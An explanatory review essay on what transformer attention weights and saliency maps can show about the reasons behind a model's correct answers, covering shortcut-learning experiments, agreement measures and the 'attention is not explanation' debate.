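# What attention patterns show about the reasons behind a model's correct answers

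## What attention is and what it means for two models to agree

Attention is how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, gathers information from its input. For each position in a text or image, the network computes weights over other positions, then combines the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. Researchers can read the weights directly, so it is tempting to look to them for the reasons behind an answer.

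Two models can reach the same score in different ways. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten copies of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, whose training differed only in the random seed. The task was to finish sentences such as "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", where the answer is Ana. All ten copies got between 91% and 99% right. In one copy, when the researchers overwrote the output of a single attention head (one of 144 units that each compute their own attention weights) with its output on a different sentence, the model switched to that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. In another copy, the smallest set of heads that a search found to have this effect contained five. Image models can differ in a similar way. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained three smile detectors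 to nearly equal accuracy, but the detectors' heat maps highlight different parts of the face.

Someone who only wants the name filled in has little reason to care how a model got its answer. But anyone deciding whether to trust the model on sentences, faces or roads that weren't in the test may have good reason to care, because a test score counts correct answers without showing what produced them.

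Two models with the same score can still give different answers. If each gets 90% of a test right but they fail on entirely different items, their answers differ on 20% of it. Comparing the answers is enough to detect this. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from a harder case, in which two models give the same answer to the same input but base it on different features. They trained pools of 100 small classifiers and found that disagreement over answers and disagreement over features do not simply rise and fall together. Attention might add information in the harder case, where comparing answers can't reveal the difference.

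### A weighted average

A transformer stores a list of numbers, a vector, at each position of its input. An attention head multiplies each vector by three matrices, which training has fixed, to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on, usually by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives a score sⱼ for each position j. The softmax function turns the scores into weights,

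aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

To turn scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights, the model raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. The weights always add up to 1, so the model has to put weight somewhere even when nothing in the input is useful. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes, among other common patterns, heads in which most positions put their weight on the first position or on a special marker, which usually doesn't mean that the first word mattered.

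The values matter as much as the weights. Suppose the three positions hold the numbers 1, 5 and 10 instead of vectors. Multiplied by their weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, these contribute 0.67, 1.2 and 0.9 to an average of about 2.8, so the position with the most attention contributes the least. A weight in this example is therefore not "a direct indication" of how important an input is relative to the others, although Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) describe weights that way in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. Researchers have argued about how often the description is wrong in real cases since Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019).

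### Whose attention?

All of this describes one head in one layer. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model by present standards, has 336 heads. On a document of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each head computes about half a million weights, one for every pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. That makes about 168 million weights for the whole model. Nobody looks at them all, so a picture captioned "the model's attention" shows an average of the weights from the layers, heads and positions that somebody chose.

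In at least one model, which heads seem to "look at the evidence" depends to a large extent on the settings used to find them. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. They ranked its heads by how much attention each sends to the image region that a question concerns, and kept the top 100. Two random halves of the same data gave nearly the same list, with 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing only the positions whose attention weights they read, for example from the last token of the prompt to the words of the question, left a median of 49 in common. Changing the type of question left 55, and changing the collection of images left 84.

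Averaging can also hide a difference or bring out a likeness. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 open models of very different sizes and makers. They multiplied each attention weight by the size of what the head writes from that position, the correction the toy case above calls for, and summed over all heads to get one number per token. A model's ranking of the tokens in a document correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models. They then summed over tokens instead, to compare how each model distributes its attention across layers, and models of different architectures agreed at only 0.37. Whether language models "attend alike" therefore depends on whether the comparison is across tokens or across layers.

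In many of the newest models, a large part of the network has no attention pattern to read. Linear-attention and state-space layers compress the preceding text into a state of limited size, and later steps cannot retrieve an individual token from it. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 17 of the 27 model releases documented in 2026 up to late September as hybrids, which combine different kinds of layer. Some of these only mix local with global attention, so their attention weights remain readable. Kimi K3, a leading model of July 2026 whose weights are public, has three recurrent layers for every layer of ordinary attention, so a complete set of its attention maps would cover only about a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens. All eleven of the strong open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared keep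 some layers that retrieve tokens explicitly, so each still has some attention patterns to examine.

### Attention weights and saliency maps

Many studies of "attention" don't use attention weights. They use saliency maps, which give each part of the input a score meant to show how much it influenced the answer. Some maps are computed from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a pixel or a word's vector changes. Others are computed by deleting a word and recording how the output changes. Grad-CAM, a popular method for images, combines the activity in a late layer with gradients to produce a coarse heat map. The smile detectors mentioned earlier are convolutional networks with no attention weights, so claims about what they "attend to" are claims about saliency.

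*Reading Why* (2026) treats attention and saliency as competing measures, and ranks the words of the same inputs separately by the attention they receive, by gradient scores and by the effect of deleting them. Maiorca and colleagues compared attention with a gradient-based measure in Qwen2.5-0.5B over 85 documents. The summed attention on each token had an average correlation of 0.635 with the token's influence on everything the model computes after it. The correlation fell to 0.534 when they used only the attention weights and ignored the size of each head's output. The two measures are related, but a token can still receive high attention and have little influence. Maiorca and colleagues also found that the influence profiles of Mamba and RWKV-4, language models with no attention mechanism, resembled the transformers' attention about as well as a transformer's own influence profile did.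 Saliency can therefore be measured in models without attention, and evidence about either attention or saliency does not automatically apply to the other.

### Faithful and plausible

A heat map of either kind works as an explanation, and an explanation can be good in two separate ways. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Suppose a model labels chest X-rays by relying on a tag that one hospital prints in the corner. A map that highlights the lungs would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the tag would be faithful but seem absurd to a doctor. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that where explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.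 One reason is that an absurd map at least prompts the doctor to look for a fault.

The hospital tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide this kind of dependence in language models. The same paper acknowledges that nobody can observe faithfulness directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and the results can change with the task and the model. Plausibility is far easier to measure. Researchers can ask people to judge it or check how closely the model's highlights match human annotators' highlights, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes both methods as standard practice.

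People often cite a match with human highlights as evidence that a model reasons well. A model answers for the right reasons when the features that caused its output are good grounds for it. A high match with human highlights supports that conclusion only if someone has separately established that the map is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows which features caused the output.

### Agreement with what?

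Attention agreement is how closely a model's attention matches a specified reference. The reference may be another model's attention, an evidence region (the part of the input that people have marked as what the answer should be based on) or human eye movements. Writers often treat these comparisons as the same, but a close match on one implies very little about the others.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style networks many times from different random starts and paired each head with its most similar counterpart in the same layer of every other copy. In an eight-layer network, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5, and longer prompts lowered it. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful pattern among models that make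 predictions from tables of data. Pairs of models that did better on held-out data also had more similar attention, with a rank correlation of 0.537. The paper takes this as a sign that good models converge on a common way of retrieving information. That may be right, and a shared shortcut is less likely because the models had trained on different datasets. But two models trained on the same flawed data can agree perfectly while both rely on the same shortcut, such as the hospital tag.

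An evidence region is meant to catch that failure. Someone who knows what the answer should rest on has to mark the region, which is simple for a photograph of a dog and much harder for a legal argument. Gaze differs from an evidence region because eye trackers record where people looked, and people look at many things they would never cite as a reason. Readers, for example, skip easy words and linger on rare ones. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attention heads with human gaze across 17 language models and reports in its title that the humanlike heads are "not the ones that compute".

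Apicella and colleagues caution that agreement between saliency maps concerns the features associated with a prediction and does not justify a causal claim about the model's internal mechanism. This applies to all of these comparisons when they use saliency maps.

### Putting a number on it

To compare two sets of attention weights, Jain and Wallace use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call the two sets P and Q and their midpoint M. The divergence is the average distance of each from the midpoint,

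JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and ln 2, about 0.69, for weights that never overlap. If one model's weights on three words are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 and another's are 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the midpoint is 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. Each model's weights diverge from the midpoint by 0.9 × ln 2, so the divergence between the models is about 0.62, close to the maximum.

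Rank correlation compares the order of the weights, not their sizes, and runs from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If one model weights three words 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and another swaps the top two, Spearman's version gives 0.5. Kendall's version gives 0.33. It is the number of word pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) counts two models as disagreeing substantially when the Spearman correlation between their feature scores is below 0.5. By that standard, 35.4% of its pairs of models disagreed although their predictions matched.

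The choice of measure can decide whether two sets of attention weights appear to agree. Weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 compared with 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 have a rank correlation of −1, which means total disagreement, but a divergence below 0.001, which means almost none. Cosine similarity, which Bali and colleagues use, can hide differences among small weights when both heads share a large one. Two heads that both put 0.9 of their weight on the first token and the remaining 0.1 on different words have a similarity of 0.99, even if only those words are of interest.

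For evidence regions, the usual measure is overlap divided by union. If annotators mark 30 pixels, the saliency map highlights 20, and 10 of these coincide, the two regions together cover 40 pixels and the score is 10/40, or 0.25. In the pointing game, a cruder measure, an image scores 1 if the map's highest point is inside the marked region and 0 if it isn't, and researchers average the scores over many images. A map that highlights 5 pixels, all inside a region of 50, scores 1 in the pointing game but only 0.1 on overlap. Bang and colleagues nevertheless found that the two measures rank 195 image classifiers in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.902. The choice of saliency method mattered more. Overlap scores ran from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so scores from the two methods can't be meaningfully compared.

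None of these measures has a natural pass mark, so a score means little without a baseline. In the pointing game, a random guess is right half the time if the region fills half the picture. Maiorca and colleagues' 0.87 is impressive mainly because the same comparison between different documents gives 0.02.

### When a difference bears on safety

A difference between two models is safety-relevant if it leads to harmful behaviour in conditions the test did not cover, or if it misleads the people who check the models. Reliance on the hospital tag is safety-relevant because it leads to harmful behaviour when the model is used in a hospital without tags, and the map of the lungs is safety-relevant because it falsely reassures the people checking the model.

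Most differences in attention have not been shown to matter for safety. Nothing suggests that a Pythia copy with five responsible heads is more dangerous than a copy with one. The difference might become a problem if an auditor found the responsible head in one version and kept monitoring it in the next. In the training run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. Even in a dangerous setting, a difference between models is not necessarily relevant to safety. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) found that equally accurate models for predicting actions in driving scenes yield significantly different explanations. To establish that this matters for safety, one would still have to show that one of the models fails on some road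 the test left out, or that an inspector would approve it based on a wrong explanation.

Researchers disagree about how much attention patterns can show about the reasons behind a model's answers. Some hold that a model whose attention falls on the right evidence over many cases is probably answering for the right reasons, so attention agreement should be considered alongside accuracy. Others deny that attention weights can show why a model answered, because very different weights can lead to the same output. A third group holds that only behaviour matters, and that a model which answers well over a wide enough range of inputs is acceptable wherever its attention falls. Those who want to test the whole computation reply that attention is one step among many, and that only interventions, which change part of the input or the network to see whether the output changes, can establish what an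 answer depended on.

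## The view that attention on the right evidence shows the right reasons

This view starts from the fact that a model relying on a shortcut can score as well on a test as a sound one, because test images tend to come from the same hospitals, websites or cameras as the training images. The standard remedy is a second test without the shortcut, such as X-rays with the hospital tag cropped out, but somebody has to suspect the tag before they can build that test. Checking where a model's attention falls seems to avoid this problem, because the auditor only has to say where the answer should come from, such as the lungs, and count how often the attention map highlights something else.

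According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, audits meant to satisfy the European Union's data protection law typically measure a model's accuracy and report its feature scores, without checking whether another accurate model would have explained the same decision differently. Some vision-language researchers also support the view that attention on the right evidence shows the right reasons. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, cites studies in which models whose attention matched human gaze tended to be more accurate, and takes them as a sign that good attention and good performance go together.

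One heat map proves little, since maps are noisy and people tend to show the striking ones. In 2024, Bang and colleagues turned the check into a score for a whole model. They compared the saliency map for every image in a test set with an evidence region, using either overlap or the pointing game, and averaged the results. They call this average "explanation alignment" and present it as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons. This implies that a low score is a warning and a high score is reassuring, but there is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

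### Two planted shortcuts

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the top-left corner of every image. In one version of the data, each digit had its own colour (red for 0, orange for 1, and so on), and in the other the colours were random. They trained a small network on each version, then tested both on images with the digit-specific colours. The network trained on those colours scored 99.6% and the other 98.1%, so the worse network looked slightly better on accuracy alone. But the strongest point of its saliency map lay on the digit in only 4.8% of images, against 69.9% for the other network. On images with random colours, the worse network's accuracy fell to 46.1%, while the other's stayed at 98.1%.

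A researcher can get the figure of 4.8% without thinking of the square. If the researcher later suspects that the network relies on the square, the same measure can confirm it. The strongest point lay on the square in 93.7% of images for the first network and in none for the second.

The scores are harder to interpret than the contrast suggests. Guessing among ten digits gives about 10%, so a network that still got 46% right with random colours had learned a good deal about the shapes of digits, even though its maps almost never peaked on them. This is possible because a map's highest point shows at most the largest influence on the answer. The sound network's maps peaked outside the digit in 30% of images, and since they didn't peak on the square either, they must have peaked on the blank background. This may be reasonable, because a gap in the stroke separates a 3 from an 8, but it means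 that even a sound model can score far below 100%.

The second experiment exaggerated a bias that already exists in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which people with black hair smile more often than people with blond hair. In the training images for one smile detector, the common pairings (black hair with a smile, blond hair without) outnumbered the rare ones by 100 to 1, and in the test images by 10 to 1. This detector scored 93.6%, but its maps never peaked on the mouth. On a balanced test its accuracy dropped to 66.2%, and on the two rare pairings it got only 15% and 47% right.

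A detector trained on balanced photographs scored 91.8% on the first test and 92.4% on the balanced one, so it was sound by ordinary standards. Its maps peaked on the mouth in 26.3% of photographs. Bang and colleagues point out that the maps often cover the cheeks and eyes, which also change when a person smiles, so they don't conclude that the detector answers for the right reasons only about a quarter of the time. The contrast between 26.3% and the biased detector's zero revealed the bias, and the researchers could see that contrast because they had trained an unbiased detector for comparison. An auditor with a single model and a score of 26.3% could not tell whether the model answers for the right reasons.

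### Three smile detectors

The three smile detectors mentioned at the outset bear most closely on what attention adds to accuracy. All are copies of one model trained on the balanced photographs, with no planted shortcut. Bang and colleagues compared the detectors' maps with several parts of the face. The table gives the share of photographs in which the map's strongest point fell on each part.

| Copy | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Skin |
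|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 99.9% |

Copy A appears to use the mouth, copy B the nose, and copy C both. Using any of these is defensible because a smile changes the whole middle of the face.

The same table shows how much an auditor's verdict depends on which region counts as evidence. Copy B's maps peak on the mouth in 0.2% of photographs and the hair-biased detector's in 0%, so an auditor who accepted only the mouth would reject both. If the auditor accepted any skin on the face, all three copies would pass with more than 99%, and the differences between them would disappear. The auditor therefore has to know every legitimate way of recognising a smile before counting a low score against a model. That is easier than guessing every possible shortcut, but it may not be much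 easier for a medical diagnosis or a legal argument.

Bang and colleagues suggest that the difference would matter if people wore masks, because one might then prefer a detector that doesn't depend on the mouth. They also suggest combining detectors that use different parts of the face. The mask case is the best example in their study of a difference in attention with practical consequences, but they didn't test it. An ordinary medical mask also covers the nose, so copy B might do no better than copy A. Pasting masks onto the test photographs would show whether it does.

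### Scores across 195 models

Bang and colleagues applied the measure beyond such small experiments, to 195 models that classify ImageNet photographs, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around each object as the evidence regions. The scores depended on the type of network as well as the saliency method. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, at least partly because they process an image in square patches, so plain gradients produce blocky maps that fit the boxes badly. The researchers conclude that scores from the two types of network aren't directly comparable. This seriously limits the measure's use in choosing between a transformer and a convolutional network.

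Agreement often did not rise with accuracy. Three models with accuracies of 81% to 82% had pointing scores of 0.68, 0.88 and 0.89. A small network with 63% accuracy scored 0.78, while two networks with 85% accuracy scored 0.51 and 0.45. The researchers think the small network scored well partly because the boxes are large and so easy to hit.

A high score can also hide a shortcut inside the evidence region. The researchers give the example of a model that attends to the apple but uses only its colour, because every apple in its training data was red. Its maps would peak on the apple every time, but it would still fail on a green one. Saliency maps show where in an image an influence lies, but the same pixels carry colour, texture and shape, so drawing the regions better cannot reveal which of these the model used.

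They also tested whether agreement predicts how well a model performs on new data. They fed images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, into each ImageNet model and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features, with one example per category. If attention on the object meant that a model had learned to recognise objects roughly as people do, high-scoring models should have done better, but the researchers found no correlation. They note that CIFAR-100 pictures usually contain a single object, so ignoring the background may bring little benefit there. That caveat is fair, but this was the study's most direct test of whether a high score is reassuring, and it gave no evidence that it is. By contrast, *From Attribution to Action* (2025) and *Saliency-R1* (2026) both report better results on unfamiliar data after training that rewards saliency on relevant regions. However,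 improving a model through such training doesn't show that an unchanged model's score predicts its performance.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The main objection to the view predates the aggregate score. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether saliency maps would alert her to this.

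They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after planting a signal in one category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Before looking at any maps, they checked whether each network relied on the signal. They counted a network as relying on it if adding the signal to other images switched the answer to the category it was planted in more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

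When the tag was in the image, the maps highlighted it. On hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the saliency method. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly. Adebayo and colleagues judged that when the images contained no tag, the maps gave no usable sign that the network relied on one.

False alarms were an equally serious problem, because they might lead an engineer to reject a good model. The maps of clean networks also highlighted the tag, even though those networks ignored it. Their similarity to the map that highlights only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks.

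The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who saw no explanations and had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating was 4 for both the clean classifier and the one with a shortcut. With heat maps, the median was 4 for the clean classifier and 3 for the faulty one. The maps may have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the faulty classifier, and its median was still 3 among people who had been told to look for shortcuts. It fell to 2 only when people had been warned and the explanation came from a method that tests a model for a feature named in advance.

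Supporters of the aggregate score can partly reply that it only requires counting how often the map peaks outside a region, whereas the people in this study had to notice something odd in a picture. The engineer's worst case, in which none of her images contains the shortcut, is also less likely on an ordinary test set, because a shortcut can only inflate a score if it works in the test images. The worst case does arise when someone investigates a single error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch. A Grad-CAM map of a misclassified image could not reveal this because the image had no patch, so the researchers had to examine the training data instead.

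The reply doesn't cover the blurred background, which has no distinct location, or the red apple, where the shortcut is inside the evidence region. Bang and colleagues planted or exaggerated two shortcuts, both plainly visible and outside the region. Their experiments show that the score can catch a shortcut nobody has named, if it is of this kind.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) answers the objection differently, arguing that similarity scores between maps are very hard to interpret. The original results give this some support. On images without the tag, the maps for faulty and clean networks did differ, even if nobody could tell what the difference meant. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four saliency methods, which is roughly "weak" by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb.

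To measure how much information the maps contain, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human inspector with a classifier. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on simple images of shapes. The classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from the heat maps of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 30 of each. It was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did better than chance on images without the signal, most clearly on those from the category that the signal had marked. So the maps contain information about hidden shortcuts that people often can't see. But the classifier learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut, so it doesn't help an engineer who has one model and doesn't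 know what is wrong with it.

### Does the map reflect the model?

The most damaging recent result concerns the false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a clue to the answer. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it was no longer a clue. The third had no watermark. Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

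The heat maps were much the same whichever version the network had trained on. With all five saliency methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the test image had the watermark and about the average when it didn't. The watermark's presence in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether it had been a clue or useless in training explained at most 3%. The area received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detecting filter, applied to the images with no network involved, produced a similar pattern.

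This can't explain the digit experiment, where both networks received images with coloured squares but the maps peaked on the square in 93.7% of images for one network and in none for the other. If it held everywhere, the view would be close to refuted, because a map that highlights the watermark would mostly show that the picture has one. The saliency methods differed, as Clark and colleagues used neither plain gradients nor Grad-CAM. The strength of the shortcut probably matters too. The coloured square predicted the digit perfectly, while the watermark was an imperfect clue, so the network could still benefit from using the animal. Maps may distinguish a model that depends almost wholly on a shortcut from one that ignores it, but do badly with the many models in between.

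Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, found a more encouraging pattern with partial shortcuts. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, adding watermarks in random corners of a varying share of the zebra pictures. For each network, they averaged the saliency of named parts of the images, such as eyes, mane and watermark. The watermark stood out once about 15% of the zebra pictures carried one. Even at 25%, accuracy with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points, but at higher shares the difference grew to 50 points. All the networks were tested on the same watermarked pictures, so the look of the watermark can't explain why its importance rose with its share in training. Saliency therefore revealed the shortcut before accuracy clearly did, as supporters of the view hope, although the researchers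 had put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves.

When the maps highlight the wrong region, either the model or the maps may be at fault. Researchers first used measures of agreement with human-marked regions largely to grade saliency methods, treating the marked region as the correct answer. Bang and colleagues adapted these measures to grade models. The two uses conflict, because if people choose a method for how closely its maps resemble human attention, a good match is no longer strong evidence about the model. Shen, for example, presents a closer match with human attention as a merit of a new method for drawing maps. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that scoring an explanation against a fixed correct region rewards the same explanation for every model, whether or not the model used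 that region. They still think explanations can help people choose among equally accurate models. For models that work on tables of data, they propose grading an explanation by whether its highest-ranked features are enough to predict the model's own output.

Another way to reduce the problem is to use the same method to map several models and compare the results, so that the method's quirks largely cancel out. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare three models: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data for the same task, and one that predicts a possible shortcut, such as a patient's sex. They rank image regions by their importance to each model and remove whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain. If the audited model's ranking still resembles the sex predictor's, the audited model is probably using sex as a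 shortcut.

On faces and chest X-rays, where only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the link between the attribute and the answer, the remaining correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97. As the number of exceptions rose to 4,000, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, while accuracy on the worst-served group rose. The comparison also avoided the common mistake of treating the presence of information in a model as evidence that the model relies on it. A simple classifier could read the attribute from the internal features of the balanced models nearly as well as from those of the biased ones, but the difference in the maps did track reliance. The auditor does not have to say where in the image the shortcut lies, but does have to name the attribute in advance and have balanced data, which gives up much of the advantage the view began with.

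Any score averaged over a whole test set can also miss a shortcut that works in only some of the images. Hinns and Martens mention a well-known collection in which about 20% of the horse pictures had a watermark. A shortcut that moved the map's peak in a tenth of images would lower a pointing score by at most ten points, far less than the gap between two of the sound smile detectors. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore sort the images by the pattern of their maps before averaging. In each of five image collections, they found several distinct patterns with different error rates, so an auditor can start with the group where errors are most common. They also tested the maps by masking the regions that the maps had linked to the task, and the models' performance fell substantially.

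## The view that attention weights cannot say why a model answered

The image classifiers discussed so far were mostly studied through saliency maps, but the dispute over attention weights themselves began with models that read text. Critics dispute the assumption that the word given the most weight mattered most to the answer. They argue that the model could often have put the weight on quite different words and still given the same answer. If they are right, attention to the right evidence reveals less than it appears to about why the answer was correct.

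### Two tests

Jain and Wallace set two tests for attention as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and replacing the weights with very different ones should change the prediction.

They trained models to classify texts, to answer questions about a passage and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a recurrent network that read the text in both directions and stored a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Because the network reads the whole text before the attention layer averages the vectors, each word's vector can hold information about many other words.

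For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and again by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation. The average correlation was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Results were similar when they measured importance by deleting one word at a time, with an average of 0.30 on film reviews. The gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the attention ranking.

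Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent network with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, and the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to 0.65. This suggests that the recurrent network causes much of the mismatch. A high weight on "waste" applies to the vector stored at that word, which in a recurrent network may depend heavily on the rest of the review.

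Jain and Wallace acknowledge that there is no agreed level the correlation should reach and that gradients are an imperfect measure of importance. They also acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose ranking is mostly noise and could lower the correlation. But the same noise should have affected the simpler encoder, which had a much higher correlation.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its stored vectors and changed only the weights. In one negative review, the model put a high weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the score by 0.006. They also searched, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for the question-answering tasks). For this review, they found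 weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and still give 0.01. In many other texts, too, the new weights came close to the maximum divergence of 0.69.

Their clearest exception was a task based on hospital records. When a model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing its attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such a record are enough to establish the diagnosis, whereas a film review usually has many signs of the writer's opinion. If so, attention may be a better guide to a model's reasons when the evidence is in one place, as it is for many questions about a document.

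### Removing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They ignored how earlier layers had mixed the words and tested only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. To test a vector's importance, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1 and checked whether the model's label changed.

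Erasing the vector with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, as a defender of attention would expect. But in the models the researchers report in most detail, both erasures left the label unchanged in 84% to 90% of documents. This surprised them because the attention layer in those models typically covered ten sentences or fewer.

They then erased vectors in ranked order until the label changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. In all 16 models whose encoder mixes neighbouring words or the whole text, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler encoder.

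Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts input components' overall importance to a model". This claim is milder than the title *Attention is not Explanation*, and it fits the results of both studies better. How much attention weights explain also depends on the task. According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), they were essential for explaining a model's reasoning in tasks that compare two texts.

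### Training a rival model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, without using those parameters. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, and its success is unsurprising. The search did not find a model that would produce those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may be one explanation of an answer without being the only one.

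They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that always gave every word the same weight. Then, for each of four datasets, they trained a complete rival model to reproduce the original model's outputs on every text while keeping its attention as different as possible from the original's. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, and the average divergence between the two models' attention.

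| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights | Rival model | Divergence of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

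On the last two tasks, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks because shuffling the weights of a model that hardly needs them gives no evidence about attention in models that do. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starts to see how much attention varies from the starting point alone. It varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

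Even under the fairer test, the rival models could predict equally well with very different attention. But their attention was more constrained than in the search that treated each text separately. For one short review, that search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained rival gave several words more than 0.1 each. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration.

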